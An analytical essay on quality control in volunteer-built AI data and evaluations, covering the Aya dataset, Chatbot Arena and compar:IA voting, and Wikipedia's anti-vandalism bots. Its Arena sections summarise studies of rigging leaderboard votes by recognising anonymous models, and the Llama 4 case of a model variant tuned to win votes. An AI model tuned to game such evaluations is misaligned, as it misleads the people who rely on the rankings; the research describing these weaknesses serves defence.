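One contributor submitted 3,684 items in English, Somali and Standard Arabic, about 1.8% of the dataset, without writing a proper prompt for any of them. The contributor split passages of text, using the beginning as the prompt and the rest as the answer. Such pairs train a model to continue text, which it could already do.

Singh and colleagues attribute this to inexperience. The project had deliberately recruited people who knew nothing about AI, and some of them did not know what "prompt" and "completion" meant. Nothing about the case suggests vandalism, and inattention is unlikely in someone who submits thousands of items. Checks for spam or toxicity would have found nothing wrong with the text. The project's incentives wouldn't have slowed the person down either, since an original pair earned two points whatever its format, and volunteers received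 certificates and clothing at 500, 1,000 and 5,000 contributions.

Early review matters more than usual for this kind of mistake. If a reviewer had looked at the first ten items and explained the format, the contributor could have written thousands of useful pairs. Aya held weekly introductory meetings that showed good and bad examples and had newcomers submit a few items live. A site could go further and block each contributor's eleventh item until someone has approved the first ten, though Somali contributors might have to wait a long time. Software could also have checked whether the prompt contained a question or an instruction, which doesn't require a second speaker of the language.

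Because the person made the same mistake every time, the data is much easier to repair than if it contained thousands of unrelated slips. Singh and colleagues suggest that an instruction such as "Complete the following partial extract of text:" would have made the prompts suitable. Every pair has an author code, so a developer can find all of one person's work and add that line automatically. Singh and colleagues think some pairs in the wrong format probably remain, and the English data includes a prompt that only states that the respiratory system is more than a conduit for oxygen.

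### The Aya Score

About halfway through the project, the team changed its leaderboard to reward quality as well as volume. The new Aya Score worked as follows:

Aya Score = max(0, Q − 3) × E + (T₊ / T) × C

E is the number of edits a person made, and Q is the average rating other volunteers gave those edits. C is the number of original pairs the person wrote, T is the number of those that received feedback, and T₊ is the number that received positive feedback. Someone with 100 edits rated 4 on average and 200 original pairs, 80% of them approved, would score 100 + 160 = 260. Edits with an average rating of 3 or less added nothing to the score.

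This improves on counting items, but many poor pairs can still outscore fewer good ones. If the 3,684 items in the wrong format were all original pairs and reviewers approved only 20% of them, they would score 737, more than 700 flawless pairs would. The formula also multiplies a person's approval share, which comes only from reviewed pairs, by all of their pairs. Someone with five approvals from five reviews would get full credit for another 1,000 pairs that nobody had read. For someone whose work has no reviews, the formula is undefined because T is zero. The score therefore worked worst in the languages that most needed a check on quality.

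After the project introduced the score, volunteers submitted more original pairs and edits, and their answers became markedly longer. Singh and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.27 between the length of a pair and its approval ratio. The evidence doesn't support the conclusion that the score raised quality.

In the guidelines that came with the score, the project urged people to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs, so longer answers show mainly that people followed instructions. Reviewers also worked from guidelines that favored fuller answers, which could produce a correlation between length and approval even if the extra sentences added nothing. The correlation is also weak. In a simple linear model, length would account for about 7% of the variation in approval (0.27 squared). Singh and colleagues themselves say that longer answers are not necessarily better.

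The before-and-after comparison is also complicated by changes in who contributed. People joined and left throughout. Discord was the only way to sign in until the team learned that few people in some countries used it and added Google sign-in. Registrations from several new countries then jumped. A change in the mix of languages could change the average length by itself, since Japanese answers are on average 31% shorter than their prompts, while Yoruba answers are about 26 times as long as theirs. A daily Discord message also counted down to the end of data collection, which may have prompted people to do more.

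The published results show volume and length over time but not approval. Even a rise in approval would be hard to interpret if new reviewers had replaced old ones. A better test would have been to introduce the score in a random half of the languages first. Speakers could then have rated a sample of pairs without knowing when or under which rules each was written, marking factual errors separately from style. The leaderboards could already filter by language, so this was probably feasible.

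### Keeping volunteers

Most annotators were very active just after joining and then contributed less, though a small group stayed active for long periods. Aya's rewards were poorly matched to this pattern, since someone who contributes for five days will rarely reach 500 items, and the daily Discord message named only the ten highest scorers. How these rewards affected skew is unknown, as with OpenAssistant's points.

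The project also relied on 84 "language ambassadors", fluent speakers who recruited others, ran joint working sessions and spotted problems in their language. *The Human Labour of Data Work*, Hall's (2025) reflection on a community-made dataset of dishes from around the world, describes similar work: building trust, making it easier to take part and explaining what a community values. Mubiru, who began by checking a list of Luganda words, now co-leads Aya's African community. In *From Reviewing Words to Building Africa's AI*, he says most members stay because of dedicated mentorship. He stayed himself, so his account is weaker evidence of why others left.

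Some volunteers left for reasons unrelated to the project's design. Burmese began with 35 motivated volunteers, who withdrew when civil war broke out. The Armenian ambassador dropped out because of a conflict, and Armenian is not in the final dataset. A small language can lose its only reviewer or recruiter to events like these. Thanking volunteers could also be difficult, since sending one T-shirt to Palestine would have cost an estimated $294.

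### Later audits and successors

No independent audit of the Aya Dataset seems to have appeared. The closest work is *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026), which examined 20 other datasets and judged each language separately. In one of them, the same process produced Hausa and Swahili translations of policy texts. The Swahili scored 93.30 for translation quality and the Hausa 66.37, below the dataset's own threshold for acceptance. An average over both languages would have hidden the failure. Onuoha and colleagues also found that measures of agreement between annotators were missing most often for the languages with the least data.

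Their method would give Aya's Malagasy and Zulu data separate verdicts. Only one person assessed each language in each dataset, but that person had to write down the evidence for every judgment, and the team reviewed doubtful cases together. A lone Zulu contributor could take a similar precaution by noting sources and uncertain word choices for a later reader.

Developers still have few alternatives in small languages. *BYOL* (2026), a project to adapt language models to new languages, counts 688 Aya pairs in Chichewa and reports no known large instruction dataset that people have made specifically for that language. The project therefore machine-translated 10,884 Aya examples from five widely used languages into Chichewa. This adds plenty of text, but speakers of other languages chose the questions.

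*InstructLR* (2025) divides the work differently for Zarma, a West African language. One AI model wrote 50,000 drafts, and a second, with access to grammar rules and glossaries, checked them. The second model corrected 2,535 drafts and sent 4,563 to five volunteer native speakers, mostly because the text wasn't fluent. This saves volunteers a great deal of time. But the checker may have missed errors in the 42,902 drafts it accepted unchanged, because both models belong to Google's Gemini family and may have the same gaps in their Zarma.

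Other volunteer projects have offered authorship of a research paper as the reward. *MMTEB* (2025), a benchmark for models that turn text into numbers for uses such as search, awarded points towards authorship and had at least one main contributor review every task. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) asked volunteers to label the language of web pages and offered authorship for 100 documents. Most contributors labelled between 100 and 200, which suggests that a reachable goal can keep people working at least until they reach it. Ten people labelled more than 1,000, so the work was still unevenly spread.

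Only 12.9% of the lines in CommonLID had labels from more than one person. Of these, 3.2% had conflicting labels, and most of the conflicts were between kinds of Arabic, where more than one label can be right. Some volunteers misunderstood the instructions and labelled single words, or gave one label to a whole page that contained several languages. The CommonLID team found these mistakes during processing, much as Aya's organisers had found their format problem. The team then checked a random sample of about 100 lines per language, which takes little work and can catch large errors, and removed three languages that had only one or two clearly mislabelled lines.

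*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) makes the most thorough changes. It collects 3,456 examples of texts that translation software gets wrong, from 307 contributors. Each contributor supplies a text, a correct translation and rules for recognising a mistake, such as using a feminine word for two male nurses. Before anyone can submit an example, software checks that the human translation passes the rules and that most machine translations fail. A fluent reviewer then approves the example or returns it with comments. Contributors are invited to be co-authors after ten accepted examples, so submitting thousands of unusable ones does not help them qualify.

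This approach would probably have caught the first of Aya's 3,684 misformatted items and prevented the rest. It suits translation errors better than open-ended answers, because a contributor can often state exactly what would make a translation wrong. It also demands more of volunteers. Those who used it made an average of ten attempts for each valid example, and many were researchers, whereas Aya's organisers wanted people without a research background.

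A second opinion is also less independent when the reviewer can see the author's reasoning. Zouhar and colleagues asked 22 people to rate a sample of translations, first without the contributors' rules and then with them. Human translations scored 4.4 points out of 100 higher than the best AI model's before the raters read the rules, and 22.7 points higher after. With the rules, the raters may have noticed real errors they had missed, or come to care about things they had considered minor. A project can separate these effects only if it records the reviewer's judgment before showing the author's explanation.

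## Chatbot Arena and compar:IA: votes from anonymous visitors

OpenAssistant and Aya asked volunteers to join a project, learn its guidelines, and write or review text. Chatbot Arena asks far less of its visitors, who type a question, read two answers and click on the better one. The site began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and a company called Arena now runs it. Its best-known product is a public ranking of chatbots, so the votes are mainly used to evaluate models, though Arena also shares conversations with developers to help them improve their models.

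The ranking matters commercially. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, and its annualized revenue had reached $100 million by June. Developers and other companies pay for detailed evaluations, but the voters are unpaid. A high rank is also free publicity, so some people have a strong reason to cheat.

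### From a vote to a rank

In Arena's battle mode, two randomly chosen models anonymously answer the visitor's prompt. The visitor can ask follow-up questions, then picks a winner or declares a tie. The site then reveals the names and draws a new pair. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the names are hidden count toward the ranking, which keeps people from voting for a brand. Arena also discards a vote if an answer reveals the model's name.

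The Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into one score per chatbot. It fits all the scores together, so a vote between two chatbots can also change the score of a third, as Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*. Suppose chatbot A has often beaten chatbot B. If B then beats a strong rival, B's score rises, and A's score rises a little too because its wins over B now count for more.

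Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model joins the ranking once its score has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes. Arena reweights the votes to correct for some pairs of models being compared more often than others. Every model gets a unique rank, which can make a trivial difference look decisive, so Arena also shows a rank spread, the best and worst ranks the model could hold, given the uncertainty in all the scores.

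The spread matters because the models are closely matched. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the top model beat the 20th-ranked one only 58% of the time, a Bradley-Terry gap of about 0.32. A win rate measured from 1,000 votes has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If the 8 points between an even contest and 58% were spread evenly over the 19 places between the two models, 3 points would equal about seven places.

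Developers can exploit this noise even when every voter is honest. Hays and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers submitted two identical copies of a model to Arena. One copy ranked several places above the other, although their confidence intervals overlapped. Each copy receives a different random sample of votes, so a developer who submits several copies has a better chance of a high rank. Hays and colleagues suggest asking developers to rank their own models. If the votes contradicted a developer's ranking, the models involved would all get the lowest of their scores, which largely removes the benefit of submitting an extra copy.

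### Arena's defences

A vote has no correct answer to check it against, so Arena's defences mostly look for suspicious behaviour. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, list the following:

- Cloudflare and Google's reCAPTCHA try to tell people from automated scripts.
- Each IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, can cast only a limited number of votes a day.
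- Software compares the votes from each IP address with the usual pattern and looks for anomalies.
- Other software sorts the prompts into categories and filters out low-quality data.
- Arena removes repeats of the most common 0.1% of prompts, so a popular test question can't dominate the ranking.

Login is a newer addition that came out of *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, a 2025 study of attacks that Yangsibo Huang, Nasr and colleagues carried out with Arena's developers. Arena was adding both login and reCAPTCHA that year.

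Requiring login should help because accounts identify people better than IP addresses do. Everyone in a school or office may share one address, so a daily limit per address can shut out honest voters, while a determined attacker can switch between many addresses. However, people can open several accounts, and some visitors will leave when a site asks them to sign in.

Arena invites people to cast as many votes as they like, but it doesn't seem to have published what share of the votes comes from its heaviest users. Outsiders probably can't work out this share, or how many people cast the released votes, because Arena releases only part of its data and describes it as prompts, outcomes and model pairings, with no mention of a code for each voter. They can still use Arena's published ranking software to check the calculation on the released votes.

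### What rigging would cost

Yangsibo Huang and colleagues simulated an attack offline, without affecting the real ranking. More than 95% of the time, they could identify which hidden model had written an answer. With that knowledge, an attacker needed roughly a thousand votes to change the ranking.

The thousand votes include only those in battles where the attacker's chosen model appeared. With more than 190 models on the site, a given model appears in about 1% of battles, so an attacker would have to go through many others. Min and colleagues estimate from the results of Yangsibo Huang and colleagues that, counting every battle, it takes more than 10,000 battles to raise a low-ranked model by one place and more than 20,000 to do the same for a high-ranked one. A daily limit per IP address is a serious obstacle at that scale.

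Min and colleagues then found a much more efficient attack, which works because every vote can affect every score. They built a copy of the ranking from about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models, treating 90% of them as the existing record and the other 10% as votes ordinary users might cast during the attack. Hundreds of rigged votes were enough to raise a model's rank. In one demonstration, about 27,000 ordinary new votes moved a model by one place, while rigging moved it up 15.

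Hundreds of votes is worryingly few, because ten people casting 50 each could reach 500 in a day, and a limit per address might not stop them. Min and colleagues warned Arena in September 2024. They tested several defences and concluded that Arena needed stronger ones, but Yangsibo Huang and colleagues estimate that the measures they worked on with Arena make attacks substantially more expensive.

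The bot checks also failed to stop a script that Zhao and colleagues ran on the live site in October 2024. The script sent 100 prompts and voted on the answers, and they had it declare every battle a tie to avoid contaminating the data. None of the three studies reports that anyone has rigged the ranking, but a few hundred well-disguised votes would be hard to notice afterwards.

### When 10% of the votes are bad

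Zhao and colleagues also used a public set of about 55,000 Arena votes, covering 64 models, to test how bad votes affect the ranking. They treated the existing ranking as correct, then replaced some of the votes and tracked the ranks of three models. The replacement votes simulated either careless visitors, who voted at random, or hostile ones, who always voted for the model being tracked.

| Model | Original rank | With 10% random votes | With 10% hostile votes |
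|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 34 | 28 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 41 | 29 |

Random votes moved one test model up five places and another down five, while hostile votes moved all three test models up. A random vote is equally likely to go to either model, so if 10% of votes are random, a 58% win rate becomes 0.9 × 58% + 0.1 × 50% = 57.2%. The gaps shrink slightly and the true order stays the same. The three test models together appeared in less than 10% of the votes, so their ranks were easy to change. With more votes, the damage from random clicking should fade.

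More data does not help against hostile votes if they remain 10% of the total. Suppose the 20th-ranked model wins 42% of its battles against the leader. With 10% hostile votes, this becomes 0.9 × 42% + 10% = 47.8%, which removes nearly three quarters of the gap. (An attacker does have to cast more votes to keep up a 10% share on a busier site.)

Real careless voters probably follow habits rather than click at random. They may pick the answer on the left or the longer one without reading either, and such habits push the ranking in a consistent direction. Arena has some evidence of this. Since March 2026 it has turned 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that votes in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the developer whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena began counting the votes in May,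 after adding corrections for both biases to the formula. A preference for the answer on the left is a useful warning sign because a site can measure it across all its votes without knowing who cast them.

Finding individual careless voters is much harder. Zhao and colleagues asked four motivated computer science students to judge answers to questions such as how to improve the education system. The students had clear guidelines and unlimited time, and rated qualities such as reasoning and writing style separately. Their agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A filter that removed people for disagreeing would have thrown out careful work.

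Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at each person's overall ranking of the models instead. People who disagree about individual answers tend to agree more about which models are better in general, so a voter whose overall ranking looks random may well be careless. This only works if the site can recognise the same person across many votes.

Arena now bases some rankings on what people do instead of how they vote. Agent Arena, which it added in June 2026 for models that carry out longer tasks, counts signals such as file downloads and retries. Users don't have to stop to vote, but these signals can mislead too. One score measured whether a model fixed its mistakes after a user corrected it, so it gave models no credit for making fewer mistakes. Arena changed the formula in September.

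### Two votes out of 57,477

Rankings can also be fragile even when nobody adds a bad vote. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Jenny Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that deleting two of 57,477 Arena votes (0.003%) moved first place from one version of OpenAI's GPT-4 to another.

In the two deleted votes, the second-placed version had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. In the Bradley-Terry model, the less expected a result is, the more it affects the scores. If a chatbot has a 95% chance of winning, a loss lowers its score with a weight of 0.95, while a win raises it with a weight of 0.05.

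Huang and Shen's team found the two votes with a worst-case search. Their software estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, deletes the most influential votes and recalculates the scores. The 57,477 votes form about 1.65 billion possible pairs, and the software looks for one of the most damaging, whereas ordinary noise doesn't select votes by their influence.

The same paper includes a test closer to ordinary noise, in which the researchers deleted a random 1% of the votes, about 575. The leader kept first place in 77 of 100 trials. When they deleted only 0.1%, it stayed first in 97% of trials, so losing two random votes would almost never change the leader.

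The random deletions also suggest that the two models were practically tied. Deleting a random 1% of a dataset typically shifts an estimate by about a tenth of its standard error. Since such a small shift changed the leader nearly a quarter of the time, the gap between the models must have been even smaller. If Arena had collected another 57,477 votes from similar people, each model would have had a nearly even chance of winning. It doesn't follow that two votes could put a mediocre chatbot in first place.

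A comparison with other rankings helps show where the fragility comes from:

| Ranking | Who judged | Smallest deletion found that changes first place |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 2 of 57,477 (0.003%) |
| NBA basketball | Nobody (game results) | 17 of 109,892 (0.016%) |
| Chatbot Arena | An AI model | 9 of 49,938 (0.018%) |
| Webdev Arena (web design) | Visitors | 18 of 10,501 (0.17%) |
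| Search Arena (web search) | Visitors | 61 of 24,469 (0.25%) |
| MT-bench | An AI model | 40 of 2,400 (1.67%) |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 (2.74%) |

The top of a basketball ranking is nearly as fragile as the top of Chatbot Arena's, even though game results contain no careless votes, so close competition is enough to make a ranking fragile. Replacing Chatbot Arena's visitors with an AI judge also didn't reduce the fragility much.

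MT-bench, an older test with 80 carefully written questions in areas such as mathematics and writing, was much sturdier. Jenny Huang and colleagues suggest its questions and expert judges as likely reasons. The experts can't fully explain it, because MT-bench was also fairly sturdy with an AI judge. The questions probably matter more, since a hard mathematics problem separates good models from bad ones better than a request for a film recommendation. MT-bench also compares only six models, so the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking are likely to be wide. Nobody seems to have tested these explanations separately.

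Arena's confidence intervals solve only part of the problem. Even when models with overlapping intervals count as tied, deleting 29 votes changes which models share first place. Any cut-off has this weakness, because some model is usually close to it. It makes sense to read the top of such a ranking as a group of models that the votes can't separate.

### compar:IA does without accounts

The French government launched its own version of Chatbot Arena, compar:IA, in October 2024. It started from Chatbot Arena's code and collects French data, which is scarce elsewhere (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, *compar:IA*, 2026). French made up 1.5% of the conversations in one large Arena dataset, compared with about 89% of the prompts on compar:IA. By 7 February 2026 the site had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes from more than 300,000 visitors.

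A visitor ticks a box to allow reuse of the data and can then start typing. There are no accounts, payments, badges or contributor leaderboards. After voting, visitors learn which models they compared and roughly how much electricity the answers used. The site stores short-term session identifiers but no names or email addresses.

This protects people who type sensitive things into a chatbot. Health, law and politics together make up about 13% of the topic labels, and a code that linked one person's questions over several months could reveal a lot about them. Before publication, software checks every conversation for personal data and removes those in which it finds any, about 5% of the total.

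Because visitors are anonymous, nobody can measure how unevenly the votes are spread among them. The totals work out at less than one vote per visitor, but the published data would look the same whether 250,000 people voted once each or 2,500 enthusiasts voted 100 times each while everyone else only chatted. The effective number of contributors would be 250,000 in the first case and 2,500 in the second.

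It also makes the ranking's margins of error less trustworthy, because the usual calculation assumes every vote is independent. Suppose each voter casts ten votes and the correlation between votes from the same person is 0.1. The variance is then 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large as the usual calculation gives, and the true margins are about 38% wider than the published ones. Without knowing who cast which vote, researchers can't estimate the real correction.

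Vandalism also becomes harder to handle, because compar:IA keeps no record of a visitor beyond a single session. Someone whose votes it rejects today can start afresh tomorrow. The site also can't measure how many visitors return. Nor can it limit how much one bloc of voters decides, since that requires knowing which votes came from the same people.

compar:IA could still include an attention test in a session, or show the same pair of answers twice with the sides swapped. It could also use the session identifiers to calculate the share of votes from the most active 1% of sessions, and publish only that figure, which would reveal nothing about any individual. Someone who visits on 20 different days would count as 20 sessions, so the figure would probably understate how much a few people dominate the votes, but it would be better than none. Termignon and colleagues say the site may later offer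 optional accounts, which would allow longer-term checks on people who sign up, though these people might vote differently from everyone else.

### A shared taste for bold text

Averaging many votes removes individual quirks but not tastes that most voters share. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, looked for such tastes in 137,293 French votes from compar:IA, leaving out ties. For each vote, they reconstructed the text on the screen at the time. They added terms to the Bradley-Terry model for differences in formatting, length and vocabulary between the two answers. This shows whether an answer with more bold text, for example, wins more often than expected given the two chatbots' overall strength.

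Three measured features stand out in the full analysis. An answer with more varied vocabulary had 16.8% higher odds of winning, one with more bold text had 11.0% higher odds, and a longer one had 8.3% higher odds. Each figure is for a one-standard-deviation difference, with the other features held equal. The effects are modest for a single vote, since 11% higher odds turn a 50% chance into 52.6%.

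They are large enough to rearrange a ranking of closely matched models. Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. The live site adjusts for length and formatting by default, but visitors can switch this off. On 27 July 2026, GPT-5.3 ranked first with the adjustment and 47th without it. Mistral Medium, from a French company, ranked 28th with it and second without it. The organisers' choice of default setting therefore affected first place far more than any plausible number of careless votes would.

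It is less clear that the adjusted ranking is better. Bold text may win votes from people who skim, in which case the adjustment removes a bias. But good models may also organise their answers well, and then the adjustment removes part of what makes them good. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a summary of many ability tests. Across 38 models, the correlation with the index was 0.72 for the original ranking, 0.70 for the version adjusted for formatting and 0.64 for the fully adjusted version. These differences could be due to chance, but they are no evidence that adjusting brings the ranking closer to ability, which a ranking of preferences doesn't have to match.

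One result hints that voters use formatting partly as a shortcut. Bold text raised the odds of winning by 15.8% when people voted after a single exchange, but by only 3.1% after a longer conversation. The effect of vocabulary was similar in both cases. Perhaps people rely less on bold text once they have read more. However, people choose whether to continue, and those who do may differ in other ways. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend showing the same answers with or without formatting, chosen at random, to see whether the votes change. An arena could run this experiment without identifying anybody.

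Visitors to compar:IA don't seem to favor the left-hand answer out of habit. The first of the two answers won 49.94% of the time. Random clicking would give the same result, so this figure doesn't rule it out.

Developers can also tune their models to voters' shared tastes. In 2025 Meta submitted an experimental version of its Llama 4 model to Arena, and it ranked second. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that Meta had tuned this version to appeal to human voters, and that the public release lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style. In response, Arena now requires developers who want an early score to confirm in writing that they will release the identical model. This prevents developers from switching models, but they can still train the public model to please voters. OpenAssistant told its rankers to ignore length, whereas visitors to an arena simply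 pick the answer they prefer.

### Who chooses to vote

*Who is the public?* (Jessica Dai, August 2026) discusses several ways to collect public feedback on AI. One is to study what users do, which captures natural behaviour but gives little information about their reasons or about non-users. Another is to recruit people for surveys and experiments, which gives researchers more control. But typical academic pay of up to $10 an hour is below the minimum wage in 30 US states, and it is hard to know how this affects who takes part. A third is to accept reports from anyone who wants to make one.

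Arena votes combine the first and third approaches and have the gaps of both. Visitors already want to use a chatbot. Dai mentions polls in which AI experts and users of Anthropic's Claude were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. People who dislike chatbots may well want different things from them, such as shorter answers or more warnings, and few of them will spend time comparing two models.

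Visitors then decide whether to vote. The compar:IA release that Zilinskas and colleagues used contains 641,277 exchanges but only about 208,000 reactions. People may be more likely to react when one answer is clearly better, or when they are curious about the models' names. Neither arena can correct for this as surveys usually do, by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, because compar:IA has no data on its voters' age or occupation, and Arena describes its community only in general terms.

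School use could soon considerably change who votes on compar:IA. PIX, a French platform for learning and certifying digital skills, has built the site into its AI course, and the organisers expected more than 1.5 million students to use it this way in 2026. If one in ten cast a single vote, that would be 150,000 votes, more than Zilinskas and colleagues had for their whole study. Natural science and education already account for 32% of the topic labels, which Termignon and colleagues think may reflect use in schools.

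Courses widen the range of voters in some ways, since they reach students who would never have looked for the site themselves. Termignon and colleagues argue that the votes show spontaneous interest because voters get no reward, but this is less convincing when a teacher has set the task. Some students will click on anything to finish. A whole class may also enter the same prompt, and a developer learns less from thirty votes on one question about photosynthesis than from thirty votes on different questions.

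The organisers could handle this without giving up anonymity by tagging links from PIX, so that the site could label those votes as coming from the course. Researchers could then calculate the ranking with and without those votes, and check whether students favour the left-hand answer more often than other visitors do.

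## Wikipedia: stopping vandalism without losing newcomers

Wikipedia, like compar:IA, accepts contributions from people it knows nothing about. Visitors can edit most articles without an account, and on English Wikipedia their changes usually appear at once. The main defence is to undo bad edits afterwards, which editors call reverting. The site keeps every earlier version of an article, so anyone can restore the one before the bad edit.

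Volunteers have spent two decades making reverts faster. This has worked well against vandalism but has probably also driven away many well-meaning people.

### What happens to a bad edit

When a visitor replaces a paragraph about a mayor with an insult, Wikipedia's software checks the edit against rules called filters before saving it. Volunteers write the filters, which can warn the visitor, mark the edit for attention or refuse it.

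If the insult gets through, a program called ClueBot NG may find it. Volunteers began building such programs in 2006, after vandals inserted the cartoon character Squidward all over the encyclopedia. The first one searched for fixed patterns of text, while ClueBot NG uses machine learning. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) reports that ClueBot NG rejected more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, half of them within five seconds.

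Gizmodo reported the developers' estimate that ClueBot NG catches 55% of all vandalism. That estimate assumes the program wrongly reverts 0.25% of good edits, and the developers can make it catch more vandalism by tolerating more mistakes, or less by tolerating fewer. Because good edits far outnumber vandalism, wrong reverts make up a much larger share of all reverts than 0.25%. If 700 of every 10,000 edits were vandalism, the program would correctly revert 385 of them and wrongly revert about 23 of the 9,300 good ones, so roughly one revert in 18 would undo a good edit.

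Patrollers, the volunteers who watch recent changes, deal with much of what is left. A system called ORES helps them by scoring how likely each edit is to be damaging, using models trained on edits that volunteers labelled. *Wikibench* (Kuo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that reviewing a day's 290,000 edits across all languages would take 483 hours without such a model and 90% less with one. The estimate allows six seconds per edit. A patroller can spot an insult in that time, but can rarely check a fact such as a date.

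Many patrollers also use Huggle, a program that queues suspicious edits and lets them revert each one with a click. If someone keeps vandalizing, administrators can block the account or IP address, or protect the page so that newcomers can't edit it.

Most vandalism disappears quickly. A study in The Signpost (2009), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, found a median repair time of four minutes, although some subtle vandalism lasted for months or years. Subtle damage can look like an improvement. Joseph (2025), in *The Challenge of Peer-Produced Websites*, a profile of the researcher Benjamin Mako Hill, describes how the clothing company North Face replaced photographs of travel destinations with similar ones showing its products.

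The speed of reverts depends heavily on ClueBot NG. The program went offline four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. *When the Levee Breaks* (2013), by Geiger and Halfaker, treats these failures as natural experiments. While the program was offline, the overall time to revert an edit nearly doubled. People reverted a smaller share of edits than usual during the failures but eventually reverted the ones they had missed, so the other defences could do the program's work, though more slowly.

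### Why newcomers stopped coming back

In March 2007, English Wikipedia had 56,400 active editors, defined as registered users who made at least five edits that month. The number then began to fall, and Halfaker and colleagues investigated whether quality control was partly responsible.

Vandals tend to get reverted and rarely plan to stay, so simply comparing reverted newcomers with the rest would be misleading. The team therefore drew 100 random newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Two researchers and three Wikipedia volunteers read the newcomers' first edits without seeing the dates and sorted the newcomers into four groups, ranging from vandals to valuable contributors. The raters agreed rather poorly on the four groups, so the team merged them into good faith and bad faith, after which 93.6% of ratings matched the collective judgment.

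The share of newcomers acting in good faith fell from 92.2% in early 2005 to 79.8% a year later, then stayed fairly steady. So newcomers weren't getting much worse when the decline began, but outcomes for those acting in good faith changed sharply.

| Good-faith newcomers | First half of 2006 | First half of 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Had an edit reverted in their first session | 6.1% | 18.2% |
| Still editing at least two months later | 25.6% | 11.7% |

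Each sample contained only about 80 good-faith newcomers. In these percentages, the number of newcomers whose edits were reverted rose from roughly 5 to 15, and the number who stayed fell from roughly 20 to 9. Chance could explain part of the difference in a single comparison like this, but retention did not recover in later samples.

The team also fitted a statistical model to all 1,708 good-faith newcomers, controlling for when they joined and how much they did in their first session. Newcomers who were reverted in that session had about 39% lower odds of staying. In a separate sample of 100,000 newcomers of every kind, a revert roughly halved the odds of staying, and a revert made with an automated tool halved them again.

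Automated reverts may hurt newcomers more because they are rarely explained. On Wikipedia, someone whose edit is reverted can customarily raise it on the article's discussion page, and the editor who reverted it is expected to reply. In 2010, editors who reverted newcomers by hand replied 56% of the time. Huggle users replied only 7% of the time, and the major bots never did. But users of Twinkle, which adds revert buttons to the ordinary web page, replied 53% of the time. Apparently a tool can save editors work without making them less likely to reply, unless editors who reply more often simply prefer Twinkle.

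Reverts in the first session can't explain most of the fall, though. The share of newcomers reverted in that session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%, but even if all of them had left, retention would have fallen only from 25.6% to about 22%. It fell to 11.7%, so people whose first edits survived must also have become much more likely to leave. Later reverts, deleted articles and automated warnings could all have contributed. By mid-2008, three quarters of new users received their first message from an automated tool. The rules had also become harder to influence, with editors accepting 12% of proposed policies in 2005 but only 7% in 2006.

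A rival explanation is that Wikipedia ran out of easy work. Halfaker and colleagues reply that only 0.362% of its articles had earned a "good" rating. This isn't very convincing, because the remaining work could be plentiful but too hard for beginners. Joseph reports a better reply from Hill, who finds that attempts to contribute keep rising on the sites he studies even as new content declines.

Wikipedia began to lose editors at about the time Facebook and smartphones spread, so the decline could have come from outside changes rather than the site's age. To distinguish between these explanations, TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill repeated much of the analysis in *Revisiting "The Rise and Decline" in a Population of Peer Production Projects*, using more than 700 large wikis hosted on Wikia (now Fandom) about subjects such as video games and popular culture. The average wiki grew for three or four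 years and then shrank. As on Wikipedia, a revert in the first session roughly halved a newcomer's odds of staying.

The wikis started in different years but declined at similar ages, so *Revisiting the 'Rise and Decline'* (2018), the Community Data Science Collective's summary of its own study, considers Facebook and smartphones unlikely causes of the decline. The Signpost (2020) charts active editors on 740 of the largest Fandom wikis and likewise describes many larger and longer-lasting volunteer projects as developing much like Wikipedia.

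The Wikia results give less support to the claim that quality control was the main cause of Wikipedia's decline. These communities rejected far fewer newcomers than Wikipedia and barely used bots, yet they declined too. TeBlunthuis and colleagues warn against drawing causal conclusions from their data. Reverts probably discourage newcomers, but something else about ageing projects also seems to matter.

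### Stopping bad edits before they appear

A site can act earlier by making people register, or by holding their edits until someone approves them. *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (2020), by Hill and Shaw, examines 136 cases in which an online community suddenly began to require accounts. The proportion of low-quality edits fell greatly, but the large majority of the edits this deterred were of higher quality. Even people who already had accounts contributed less.

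Both results are possible because most edits are good. Suppose a site receives 100 edits, 20 of them bad, and a new rule stops 16 bad ones and 30 good ones. The share of bad edits falls from 20% to 7%, even though 30 of the 46 lost edits were good.

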